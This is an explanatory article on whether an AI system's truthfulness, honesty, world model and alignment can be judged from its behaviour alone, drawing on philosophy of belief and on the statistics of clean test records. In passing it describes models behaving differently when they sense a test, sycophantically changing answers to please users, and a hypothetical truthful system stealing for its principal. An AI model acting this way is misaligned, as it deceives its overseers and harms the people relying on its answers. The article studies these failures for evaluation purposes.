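# Can an AI system be judged aligned with reality from outside the model?

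## What "aligned with reality" and "from outside the model" mean

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is aligned with reality, in a loose sense, when its statements, assumptions or aims fit the world it works in. A system can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. For language models, which learn from large amounts of text to write replies to what people type, researchers distinguish truthfulness, honesty, the accuracy of a world model, and alignment in the narrower sense of having the intended aims. Judging a model from outside means judging it by its answers, its actions and their effects, without reading the internal numbers that produce them. Nearly everyone who uses a language model has to judge it this way, as do many of the people whose job is to check it.

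### Four questions about one answer

Suppose a county engineer asks an AI assistant whether an old road bridge is safe for forty-tonne lorries, and the assistant answers yes.

The engineer mostly wants to know whether the assistant's answer matches the facts about the bridge. This is truthfulness, and it doesn't depend on how the assistant arrived at the answer.

A model is honest when it says what it takes to be true. If the assistant says the bridge will hold, but everything else it does treats the bridge as weak, such as planning lorry routes around it, then its answer is dishonest even if the bridge would hold. Philosophers dispute whether a machine takes anything to be true. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use a working definition of a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pressures it to lie.

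The assistant's answer about the bridge also reflects its world model, which is the picture of how the world works that a system's predictions or choices imply. A good world model of bridges would include the facts that steel weakens under repeated load and that floods wash out foundations. The assistant might instead have learned that freshly painted bridges are safe. If this bridge is sound and has fresh paint, the answer is true and honest, but the world model is still wrong. The error shows up when the engineer asks about an unsafe bridge with fresh paint and the assistant calls it safe.

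AI researchers usually call a system aligned when its aims and dispositions match those its developers or users intend. Suppose an assistant is asked whether a bridge is safe. If it searches the inspection records as well as it can but overlooks a crack, it has made an honest factual error and is not misaligned. If it answers yes because its training rewarded it for keeping traffic moving, it is misaligned even if the bridge is safe.

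Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, write three of these relations as implications that must hold for every statement S:

- truthful: if the system states S, then S is true
- honest: if the system states S, then it believes S
- undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true

Being undeluded is close to having an accurate world model, although a system can have true beliefs without understanding how the things they describe are related. The second and third lines together imply the first, so a system that is honest and undeluded is truthful. As Evans and colleagues point out, a system that has no beliefs and says nothing satisfies all three. Truthfulness in this narrow sense also allows a system to withhold what it knows. An assistant that finds a crack and doesn't mention it has told no falsehood, but the engineer would still be right to feel badly served.

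### Cases that separate them

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) separates honesty from truth with two examples of a football referee deciding whether a player is offside. The first referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When he repeats one of their rare wrong calls, he is honest and his world model is accurate, but he lacks the information to make the right call. The second referee has linesmen who never err, but he is convinced that someone has bribed them. When they correctly report that a goal was onside, he discounts the report and rules it offside. He is also honest, but he is wrong because his world model is wrong.

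Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the system's best guess. Let Y be the fact in question, and let P be the probabilities that follow from the system's own model of the world, given what it has observed. The answer y is honest if P(Y = y) is at least as large as P(Y = ŷ) for every alternative ŷ. They also prove that, in suitable environments, honest and truthful answers coincide once a system is capable enough and has observed enough to pick out the right answer. The distinction between honesty and truthfulness therefore matters most when the system lacks information or has learned the wrong model of the world, and someone who cannot see inside the system often will not know whether either is true.

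A model can learn falsehoods from its training. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes world knowledge, the facts that people generally accept, from model knowledge, what a particular model has learned. Its example is a model trained on the false statement that Abraham Lincoln was the first president of the United States. When this model answers "Lincoln", it is honest but untruthful, because the answer matches what it has learned and contradicts world knowledge. The paper calls this a faithful hallucination. A hallucination is unfaithful when the model makes up something that conflicts with what it has learned, or when it has learned nothing relevant. According to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Slocum and colleagues found in 2025 that further training can implant facts in real models that then behave much like genuine knowledge,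 though implanted facts that contradict basic facts about the world stay brittle.

A model can answer dishonestly just to agree with the user. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes a test set built from multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. The researchers first record which answer the model prefers when asked neutrally, for instance (A) for the integral of x². Then they ask again and add that the user thinks the answer is (D). A model that now answers (D) has contradicted itself to please the user. The new answer is usually false as well, but if the model's original choice was wrong and the user was right, the model has given a true answer dishonestly.

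Evans and colleagues give the clearest cases for alignment. They imagine a truthful system whose objective is to maximise the bank balance of its principal, the person it works for. It could steal from other people's accounts without ever stating a falsehood. Its principal cares about more than money and never wanted this, so the system is truthful but misaligned. Conversely, a system can be perfectly aligned with a principal who wants to deceive others, and lie on his behalf. For example, a contractor's assistant might write a false safety certificate because the contractor asked for one. This example also shows that "aligned" is incomplete without saying with whom, since the contractor's intentions are not the county's, and probably not the developer's either.

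Evans and colleagues argue against making honesty the only standard, even though no system can know everything. If training rewards a system for honesty and also for asserting a particular falsehood, the easiest way to earn both rewards is to believe the falsehood. Honesty is also hard to locate in a system made of many parts. A company's spokesperson may sincerely repeat what her colleagues know to be false, and an assistant that passes on the output of a dozen other programs may be in a similar position. Whether a claim that a bridge will hold is true depends on the bridge, not on what any part of the system believes.

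### Calibration

If an engineer asks whether a bridge is safe, an assistant that puts the chance at 55% might simply answer "safe". That is its best guess, so it counts as honest under the definition that Friedl and colleagues use, even though the engineer would have preferred to hear the 55%.

A model's stated confidence is useful if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true, and likewise at other levels. If the assistant says "70% sure it is safe" about 200 bridges and 140 of them are safe, it is calibrated at that level. If only 100 are safe, it is overconfident. Calibration applies to a set of answers rather than a single one, and measuring it requires finding out which bridges are safe.

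A well-calibrated assistant can still be unhelpful or dishonest. Suppose 700 of a county's 1,000 bridges are sound. An assistant that gives every bridge a 70% chance of being sound is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone choose a route. If its other behaviour shows that it can tell which 300 are weak, it is also dishonest. This is why Yang and colleagues warn that a well-calibrated model is not necessarily honest. Researchers score calibration against the world, but honesty depends on what the model has learned.

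### Ground truth, and three ways of lacking it

Ground truth is the correct answer or label that someone can check a judgement against. For the bridge, it might be the result of a load test. An evaluator may lack it for three quite different reasons.

Observing a fact directly may be possible but impractical. A county can load-test a bridge, but each test closes the road for a week and the county has 1,000 bridges. Friedl and colleagues call a fact latent for anyone who cannot observe it directly, so a fact that is latent for one observer may be plain to another. Astronomers had inferred Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but the planet stayed latent for them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. An observer may also have the data but lack the skill to interpret it. For example, a drone may stream its laser measurements to an operator who cannot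 make out any shapes in them. With money, instruments or expertise, evaluators can overcome these obstacles, at least for a sample of cases.

The answer may also depend on future events. Nobody can check today whether the bridge will stand for another thirty years, and the answer will come too late to inform the decision. Forecasts about next month are easier to check, because an evaluator can collect many of them, wait, and score them.

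People may also dispute whether a question has a correct answer. Engineers can agree on the probability that the bridge fails and still disagree about whether it is "safe enough", because they weigh the cost of closure against the risk differently, and inspecting the bridge won't settle that disagreement. Some philosophers would say that a correct answer still exists and others that none does, but in either case an evaluator with no agreed way to decide can't score a model's answer. Ren and colleagues exclude questions with subjective or widely debated answers from their test, which avoids ambiguous scoring but leaves those questions untested.

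Even where labels exist, they record people's judgements, which can be wrong. If an inspector signs off an unsafe bridge, a model that matches his judgements perfectly will repeat the mistake.

### Outside and inside evidence

Outside evidence is a model's answers, its actions and their effects in the world. Inside evidence is what researchers read from its weights (the numbers training sets) or its activations (the numbers it computes for each input).

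*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access that an auditor may have. Black-box access lets the auditor choose inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the model's probabilities for each possible next word. White-box access gives full access to the model, including the ability to train it further. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, training data, source code and the developer's own test results. This term is easy to confuse with "from outside the model", but it refers to records of how people built the system. Those records are distinct from the system's behaviour and internals, though they can change how an auditor interprets both.

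Casper and colleagues think black-box access is too weak for a rigorous audit. Auditors can't try every possible input, so they must guess which ones matter, and they miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats the same access as the minimum that every audit needs, on the grounds that it provides concrete evidence about the particular system and shows how that system would behave in practice. Both views can be right, but the second assumes that a model behaves in use as it does under test. That assumption fails when a model has evaluation awareness, meaning that its behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested. If the assistant mentions cracks when a question reads like an examination but omits them when it reads like a busy engineer's email, a clean test record is weak evidence of how the assistant will answer the emails.

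Any test that sorts models into sound and unsound can err in two ways. It can flag a sound model, such as an honest assistant whose clumsy wording looks evasive, which is a false alarm. It can also pass an unsound model, which is a miss. A stricter threshold usually reduces misses but increases false alarms, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate.

Many models write out reasoning before they answer. Anyone can read this text without access to the weights, if the developer shows it, but people treat it as a report of the process that led to the answer. Evans and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explanation. A rationalising explanation gives reasons to believe a statement, while a process explanation describes how the system actually reached it. If a model says a bridge is safe, "The May inspection found no cracks" may be an excellent reason to believe it and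 still have played no part in producing the answer. Written reasoning is best treated as outside evidence that contains a claim about the model's internal process, and that claim needs to be checked separately.

### Which evidence bears on which question

Truthfulness is the easiest of the four to judge from outside, because an evaluator needs only the statement and the ground truth. To judge calibration, the evaluator needs both for many statements, along with the confidence stated for each. Examining the model's internals does not supply missing ground truth, since even a perfect reading of the Lincoln model would show only that its answer is Lincoln, not whether that answer is correct.

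Behaviour also reveals a world model, but only across many connected questions or choices. A system could give one correct answer about one bridge by considering the load, as an engineer would, or by relying on the fresh paint. Questions that vary the paint and the load separately can distinguish the two. Evidence from inside the model may also show whether the system represents loads at all, and where.

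Honesty is harder to judge from outside because what the model takes to be true can't be observed directly. Knowing whether an answer is true or false doesn't establish whether it is honest, as the Lincoln model and the flattering mathematician show. An outside judge has to infer what the model believes, and the methods for doing so have weaknesses. Yang and colleagues infer what a model knows from how often it answers correctly. They draw ten replies to a question and, at their usual threshold, count it as known if at least one is right. They acknowledge that this assumes the model's knowledge mostly agrees with world knowledge. Applied to the Lincoln model, the method would class the question as unknown and mark down the model's sincere reply. Ren and colleagues avoid that mistake by comparing answers given with and without pressure, but their method relies on the unpressured answer being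 sincere.

Evidence from inside the model may be more direct. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports a finding by Orgad and colleagues that a model may encode the correct answer while writing a wrong one, which no single reply would reveal. It also cautions that a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, can learn the task itself and so fail to show what the model encodes. Training records help too. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), one criterion for a model believing a statement is that it predicts well on training text that it could not have predicted well without absorbing the statement.

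Alignment concerns a system's aims. Evans and colleagues write that evaluators judge truthfulness against the external world, but alignment by a system's internal motivation and goals. Actions and their effects are often good evidence about aims. Theft from a stranger's account is strong evidence of misalignment, but good conduct is more ambiguous. An assistant that aims for safe bridges and one that aims for the engineer's approval will give the same answers for as long as the engineer can check them.

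## Philosophical arguments on whether a model can match the world

A model's beliefs can match the world only if it has beliefs, and philosophers disagree about whether it does. Their disagreement affects how much an outsider can learn from the model's behaviour. If a belief is a hidden internal state, behaviour is at best a clue to it. But if having a belief consists in behaving in a certain way, someone who observes enough of the behaviour has all the evidence there could be.

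### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. A cook who knows what happens to a pot left on the burner relies on physics. Someone who sets an alarm clock relies on its design, and needn't know whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The third way, which often works better for people and chess computers, is to assume that the thing is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. He argues that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", and he applies the stance even to a thermostat.

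Dennett's view is a form of interpretivism, the position that a system has beliefs if we can explain its behaviour well by assuming that it is rational and has those beliefs. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) extends this to language models. When a model produces a new name that refers to something, we can explain the result more easily by attributing beliefs and intentions to the model than by describing the details of its computation. Interpretivists should count that as evidence that the model has them.

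*AI and World Models* (2026) denies that there are beliefs inside a language model, and attributes the contrary impression to a human instinct to see a mind in anything that can converse. That instinct is sometimes wrong, but this alone doesn't show that it is wrong about language models. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, is more tolerant of talk about a model's beliefs. People say that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, which does no harm because nobody then tries to correct the watch by talking to it. In a later clarification, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he rejects the reading that these systems are just next-word predictors and so could never have beliefs. He thinks it misleading to attribute beliefs to a language model in the strict sense, because it is a passive function that takes in a sequence of words and returns probabilities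 for the next one. A chatbot built around that function can act, so the objection doesn't automatically apply to it.

Interpretivism may also make beliefs too easy to attribute. Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences will rationalise any behaviour. If an assistant calls a bridge unsafe and then routes every lorry over it, an interpreter can still say it believes the bridge is unsafe by supposing that it wants the lorries to crash. Attributing beliefs is informative only if the interpreter accepts some limits on how beliefs and actions can fit together.

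Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, set such limits and tested whether models stay within them. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, which player is the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and which way a social science experiment came out. For every case they put 16 different requests to the model. Some asked how probable the event was, while others asked for a decision, such as whether to order the test or accept a bet. They then supposed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, stood for the model's degree of belief in that case, and that it governed each yes-or-no decision by the rule

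logit P(yes | z) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and α and β are fixed for each type of request. Because β must be positive, a stronger belief can only make "yes" more likely. This rules out the lorries-in-the-river kind of explanation.

For the most capable models, the researchers could infer a single number, z, from a model's probability answers and use it to predict its decisions, or do the reverse. These predictions ranked cases correctly between 80% and 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second number did not detectably improve them. Weaker models were much less predictable, and many of them said yes only at better odds when the same choice was presented as a bet.

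These results support the interpretivist view of capable models, at least for single decisions with two possible states of the world. They don't settle the older dispute, since, as Smolin and Wilder say, a sceptic can accept every number and still deny that z is a belief. They also leave open what has the belief. When two models reasoned about the same case several times, about half of the variation in their stated probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning they had just written. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) uses the same pragmatic definition of belief and reports that changes of context easily alter a model's beliefs, and that a model may take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a part in it. An outsider who establishes what an assistant believes in one conversation may therefore learn little about what it believes in the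 next.

### Must most of a speaker's beliefs be true?

Dennett, an interpretivist, concludes that anything that really has beliefs has mostly true ones. His rule is to start by attributing to a system all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation, which itself consists mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes there is a snake on the barstool still believes, truly, that he is in a bar, that he is near the stool, and that he seems to see a snake. Dennett guesses that fewer than one in ten of a person's beliefs would fall outside the rule.

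The philosopher Donald Davidson reached a stronger conclusion, starting from the problem he set out in "Radical Interpretation" (1973). A linguist is among people whose language she doesn't know at all, and a man says something as rain begins to fall. She can't find out what his sentence means without knowing what he believes, or what he believes without knowing what his sentences mean. As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, his solution is for the linguist to assume that the speaker is mostly right, which lets her match the sentence with the rain. Davidson calls this assumption the principle of charity and regards it as part of what interpretation is, so no interpreter can choose to do without it. Once the linguist understands most of the language, she can pick out the occasional false belief.

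The linguist could therefore never discover that the speaker is wrong about nearly everything, because translations that made almost all of his sentences false would probably be bad translations. Davidson went further and claimed that belief is "in its nature veridical", as quoted in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*. His reason was that our most basic beliefs are about whatever in our surroundings causes them. To answer the worry that linguist and speaker might share the same mistakes, he imagined an interpreter who knows everything and uses the same method. She too would have to find the speaker mostly right, and since she would judge him by the truth, most of his beliefs would be true. *Davidson and the omniscient interpreter*, a set of course notes, leaves open whether this argument works. One reason for doubt is that someone who knew everything might not need to assume agreement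 in order to understand people.

Davidson's argument is weaker for a language model than for the speaker he describes, because people who question a model in English don't have to work out its language from nothing. They assume its words mean what theirs do, and on that assumption they could observe wholesale error. Suppose a company trains a model on text in which someone has swapped the words "bridge" and "tunnel" throughout. The model then produces sentences such as "Bridges run underground" and "Ships pass beneath tunnels." A charitable interpreter will say that it has true beliefs and an odd vocabulary, while an engineer who hasn't noticed the swap will say that it is wrong about every bridge. The model's answers fit both descriptions, and the charitable description won't help the engineer until someone tells her about the swap.

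A model's statements also have different causes from a human speaker's. Davidson's interpreter works out what a sentence means from the "events and objects in the outside world" that lead the speaker to hold it true, according to a passage quoted in *Davidson's philosophy of language of the field linguist*. Rain leads the man to say his sentence, but other text leads a model to say that it rained in Bergen yesterday. If the model's beliefs are about their immediate causes, they are about text, and could be almost entirely true without being a reliable guide to the weather. A defender of Davidson can trace the causes further back, through the text to the people who wrote it and the rain they saw. That seems the better reading, since most people also know about Bergen's weather only from what others say. On this reading, the model's beliefs have a fair chance of being true where the writers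 were right, but charity gives no assurance that they are true where the writers were all wrong.

David Lewis, another philosopher in this tradition, had a version of charity that allows for wholesale error. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, quote his advice to attribute even the errors that we would have made ourselves with the same evidence and training. They note that developers, who control a model's training text and prompts, could deceive it completely, like the demon in Descartes. An interpreter who follows Lewis and knows that the training text was full of falsehoods should expect the model to believe falsehoods. An interpreter outside the model can therefore reasonably conclude that it is in wholesale error, but needs to know its training data as well as its answers.

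Charity also presupposes some stable common ground. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) looked for it in eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. They chose five claims that any interpreter would take for granted: two and two make four, the Earth is round, evolution occurred, people landed on the Moon, and Madrid is the capital of Spain. After each model rejected a falsehood that contradicted one of these claims, the researchers pressed it to change its answer without offering any evidence about the claim. They might get the model to agree that it and the user were friends and that friends trust each other, or that its convictions were only statistics and therefore not knowledge. Some models eventually accepted that Barcelona is the capital. The newer models held out longer and resisted some tactics that had worked on the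 older ones, but the researchers still got models to give up or suspend the claims.

Sokol and colleagues searched for conversations in which a model gives way, so their examples don't show how often this happens. A person might also say that the Earth is flat to end a tedious argument, without believing it. Still, the linguist's method depends on speakers who keep calling rain "rain" even when a friend would prefer that they didn't. An interpreter has to decide which conversations show what a model takes to be true, and the principle of charity doesn't help her make that decision.

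Even if Davidson is right, it follows only that most of a speaker's beliefs are true, and a vast number of those are mundane beliefs about cups, rain and the order of the numbers. A model can be right about all of these and still be wrong about every bridge in a county.

### Indifference to truth

Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that looking for true and false beliefs in chatbots misdescribes what they do. They take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom a liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. On their account, developers design language models to produce text that looks human-written, with no concern for whether it is true. They therefore object to calling a model's errors hallucinations, since that suggests a system that tries to perceive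 the world and occasionally fails. They call text produced with this indifference to truth soft bullshit. Hard bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about the speaker's aims, so whether a chatbot produces it depends on whether it can have intentions.

High accuracy doesn't refute this charge, because a bullshitter can be right most of the time. If the charge is correct, the model produces true and false answers about a bridge by the same process, with no more regard for the truth in one case than in the other.

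Herrmann and Levinstein answer a similar claim, that a language model knows nothing because all it does is predict sequences. They argue that we cannot infer how a system works just from what it was trained to achieve. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people track the truth in some domains because doing so helped. Similarly, a model will better predict the next line of an engineer's report if it has learned what heavy loads do to old steel. A model trained to produce plausible text may therefore track the truth, and whether a given model does is an empirical question.

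In this form the reply answers only half of the charge. It shows that a model may track the truth, but Frankfurt's bullshitter might know the truth and ignore it when he speaks. Herrmann and Levinstein give a reason to take that possibility seriously. They describe the later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers and the model gets better at telling users what they want to hear. A model could use accurate information about bridges to work out which answer will please. An evaluator can test for this from outside by changing the facts in a question while keeping the user's wishes the same, and then changing the wishes while keeping the facts the same. If the answer follows the wishes, the accusation of indifference is fair for that kind of question, even if the model's information is accurate.

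### What an internal state must do to count as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a model. With people, an economist can offer a dollar if it rains or a dollar if it doesn't, and see which they choose. A model can't receive the dollar, and it isn't clear that it would want one. Researchers can, on the other hand, read and alter everything inside it. The authors therefore look for an internal representation of truth, something by which the model marks statements as true or false and which helps determine what it writes. They propose four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

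- accuracy: on settled questions where the model ought to know the answer, the representation is mostly right
- coherence: it respects logic and doesn't change when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning
- uniformity: the same way of reading it works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers
- use: the model relies on it in producing its output

Levinstein and Herrmann note that accuracy is close to Davidson's charity, but accuracy isn't enough by itself. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes that did well at telling true statements from false ones. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which showed that they had not been detecting truth. Better data won't fully solve the problem, because researchers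 can only test accuracy on questions that people have settled. For those questions, "true" coincides with "accepted by scientists" and "easy to verify online". These properties differ on unsettled questions, where a reading of the model's beliefs would be most valuable.

To test for use, researchers alter the suspected representation and check whether the model's behaviour changes. If they push "umbrellas keep people dry" towards false and the model starts recommending a newspaper for a walk in the rain, the representation was functioning as a belief. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applied all four requirements. In large models, accuracy was strong and steering the representation reliably changed behaviour. Coherence was only moderate, and probes trained on varied data found directions that held across subject areas.

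An interpretivist can reply that belief doesn't depend on meeting these requirements, since people successfully attributed beliefs to one another for millennia without looking inside anyone's head. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this, and defend their requirements as practical ones for a case in which there is little behaviour to observe and internal access is good. Smolin and Wilder's experiments have weakened the point about limited behaviour, because a modest number of answers from capable models was enough to predict the rest. The requirement of use still matters, because the same beliefs can produce quite different conduct. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that true beliefs help a system whether its goal is to inform people or to deceive them.

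### Three standards for matching reality

Suppose a model has beliefs. Philosophers have offered several accounts of what makes a belief true, and each suggests a different test.

According to the correspondence theory, a belief is true if the world is as the belief represents it. The definition of truthfulness in the previous section relies on something like this theory. Under that definition, an evaluator compares the model's answer with the facts, which she can do only where she has ground truth.

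According to the coherence theory, a belief is true if it fits into a comprehensive and consistent system of beliefs. An evaluator can test for coherence without knowing any of the answers. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model that gives both a 90% chance has made a mistake. Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because a model that consistently reports what most Westerners believe, or what is true in some well-constructed novel, can be as coherent as one that reports the facts. In a passage quoted in *Davidson and coherence* (2012), Davidson answers that since most of a person's beliefs must be true, we may presume that any belief which coheres with most of the others is true as well. This presumption depends on the premise that most of the beliefs are true, which is weakest for a model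 whose beliefs all come from text that may share the same errors.

On a pragmatic view, a picture of the world is good to the extent that its predictions come true. An AI system can be tested against this standard by scoring its forecasts, since the answers can't have been in its training data. One justification for the standard is what McKay and Dennett describe as a prevailing assumption about evolution, that the beliefs that best serve an organism's survival are those closest to reality. However, a false picture can predict well for as long as conditions don't change. For example, an assistant that judges bridges by their paint will forecast collapses perfectly in a county that paints only its sound bridges. Forecasts also can't separate two theories that predict the same observations, or test answers to questions without observable consequences.

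*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* suggests that an evaluator's choice of standard matters, because systems that do well on one may not do well on others. The researchers considered defining truth as predictive power, as agreement with some fundamental reality, or as surviving attempts at falsification, and found all of these hard to put into practice outside fields like mathematics. They instead measured several failings separately, including inconsistency, confirmation bias and repeating conventional wisdom. Training models to improve on one measure was useless or harmful for another about half the time. When the researchers varied the instructions given to models, accuracy in forecasting events did not correlate with accuracy in reviewing academic papers. They call the study preliminary, but its results don't support the idea that being in touch with reality is a single quality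 that any convenient test will measure.

The engineer wants to know whether the model corresponds to the world. Coherence and successful prediction are evidence that it does, and this evidence is stronger when fewer false accounts of the world would have passed the same test.

### Would a truth-seeking system be aligned?

Some people hope that a system which pursued the truth well enough would need no separate work on its aims. Elon Musk, quoted in Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025), has called for a "TruthGPT" that tries to understand the nature of the universe. In the idea's favor, Nielsen writes that "understand reality as deeply as possible" is a simple, well-defined goal with an objective basis, whereas alignment depends on complicated limits that people struggle to agree on. A supporter could add that such a system would have no reason to flatter anyone, would correct its own mistakes,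 including mistakes about what people want, and would keep humanity around because people are among the most interesting things in the universe.

Nielsen himself draws a different conclusion. He thinks alignment is unstable because truth-seeking is the easier target, so people will build systems that pursue it without restrictions. His example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superhuman system to design a virus as contagious as measles and as lethal as Ebola. A system with a perfect understanding of virology is what the cultist needs. Nielsen also points to quantum mechanics, which helped bring about both modern medicine and nuclear weapons, and doubts that anyone could have had the first without the second.

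The goal may also be less well defined than it looks, because there are endlessly many truths and most of them aren't worth knowing. Dennett remarks that he could easily learn the ratio of people wearing spectacles to people wearing trousers in a room, but usually doesn't because it doesn't interest him. A system that spent a century counting grains of sand would acquire many true beliefs. Designers who want it to seek deep or important truths instead need a view about what is important, and reality doesn't obviously provide one.

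The main objection is that a system's accurate beliefs don't determine its aims. A fire inspector and an arsonist may agree about which buildings would burn fastest. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* states the general claim, called the orthogonality thesis, that a system's intelligence and its goals are not linked, so even a very advanced system could devote itself to making paperclips. The truthful but misaligned system in the previous section, which steals to increase its principal's bank balance, is a less extreme example. Making curiosity the system's aim doesn't answer the objection, because curiosity can also conflict with our aims. A system might find people interesting without treating them well, as a researcher might with mice.

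A moral realist, who holds that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them, could reply that moral facts are part of reality, so a system that understood reality would know them. It would know that helping the cultist is wrong in the same way that it knows the virus is lethal.

This reply depends on more than the existence of moral facts. A system must also be able to discover them, and it's unclear how prediction or observation would teach it that cruelty is wrong, rather than just that people say so. Knowing what is right must then move the system to do it. Some philosophers hold that a sincere moral judgement always brings some motivation, but others think a person can know that something is wrong and not care, and a machine might be like that person. If all these conditions hold, the system will be good, but it may still not be aligned in the sense used here. Such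 an assistant would refuse to write the false safety certificate, against the contractor's intentions. It would also depart from its developers' intentions if their moral views were mistaken.

### Values without moral facts

If there are no moral facts independent of what people think and feel, nothing can serve as ground truth for whether it is right to keep open a bridge that may be unsafe. In that case, how an evaluator should treat a model's moral answers depends on what moral statements are.

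Error theorists think that moral statements are attempts to describe moral facts, and that they always fail. On this view, "it would be wrong to close the bridge" and "it would be wrong to keep it open" are both false, so a perfectly truthful assistant would assert neither. Expressivists think that moral statements express attitudes. In the simplest version of the view, these statements are neither true nor false, so a model can't be truthful or untruthful in making them, though an evaluator could still check whether the attitudes it expresses agree with its choices. Relativists hold that moral statements are true or false relative to the outlook of some person or group. On their view, the ground truth consists of facts about people, and a survey can uncover some of them, but someone still has to decide whether to survey the lorry drivers, who want the bridge open, or the families who live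 beneath it. Everyone might agree after learning all the relevant facts, but nobody has been able to check whether they would.

Alignment in the narrower sense, where a system has the aims its developers intend, is still possible on all of these views. Whether a system has those aims is a fact about the system and its developers, even if nothing is right or wrong. For example, the county can want the bridge closed whenever the risk of collapse exceeds one in ten thousand, and an assistant either pursues that aim or doesn't.

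An evaluator who is a moral realist is hardly better equipped in practice than one who rejects moral facts, since no instrument measures wrongness and both have to rely on people's moral judgements. But the realist treats those judgements as fallible evidence of moral facts. This difference matters if a very capable model comes to disagree with almost everyone about a moral question. The realist has to consider that the model may be right about something people have missed, as Copernicus was about the planets, while the other evaluator will say that it has acquired different values from ours. Even if both watched the model give the same answers for years, no test that both accept could settle whether it had made a moral discovery or was misaligned.

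## Mathematical results on what a model's behaviour can prove

A single bad act can refute the claim that a model is aligned, but no finite run of good acts can prove it. Even if the county's assistant has written 3,000 true safety certificates, the next one may be false. A false certificate that nobody asked for would show that the assistant sometimes writes them, but an observer would have to rule out an honest mistake before calling it misalignment.

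Mathematics can show how much a record of good behaviour proves, which depends heavily on what else the observer may assume about the model.

### How much a clean record shows

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of the questions people put to it, and an evaluator picks n test questions at random from the same supply. The chance that all n answers are good is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is large this chance is tiny, so a clean record is evidence against large failure rates. To find the largest rate that the record leaves reasonably open, the evaluator sets the chance to 5%:

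(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n independent tests without a failure, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the limit on its failure rate is one in 1,000. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) goes from test results to expected failures in deployment by multiplying the failure rate by the number of uses. A model that passed all 3,000 tests could therefore still fail 1,000 times in a million uses.

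The true number may well be lower. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace assumed that every possible failure rate was equally likely before the tests. On that assumption, the chance that the next use fails after n tests without a failure is 1/(n + 2). A million uses would then produce about 333 failures on average, and the chance of no failures would be 0.3%.

The rule of three assumes that the evaluator fixed the number of tests in advance. An evaluator who keeps testing until the record looks good enough needs a different calculation. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next test will reveal a failure nobody has seen before, and the bound is valid no matter when the evaluator stops. The chance of a new failure never rises as testing continues, and it approaches zero. But nobody can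 say beforehand how long this will take without making assumptions about the inputs, since a system may have a very large number of different failures that are each very rare.

A clean test record is stronger evidence against common failures than against rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two possible failure rates for a model, one half the other. Suppose the model passes 520 tests, the number of harmful requests in a public set called AdvBench. This multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by almost 14 if the rates are 1% and 0.5%, but by only 1.3 if they are 0.1% and 0.05%. When the higher rate is below about 14 in a million, even 100,000 clean tests would not double the odds. Those are the rates that matter for catastrophic failures, because even one in a million may be too many.

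Kaur's calculation also qualifies the asymmetry between good and bad acts. One failure refutes the claim that a model never fails, but developers usually claim only that failures are rare. In the example comparing failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, a single failure in 520 tests favours the lower rate by nearly seven to one, because a model with the higher rate would fail about five times on average.

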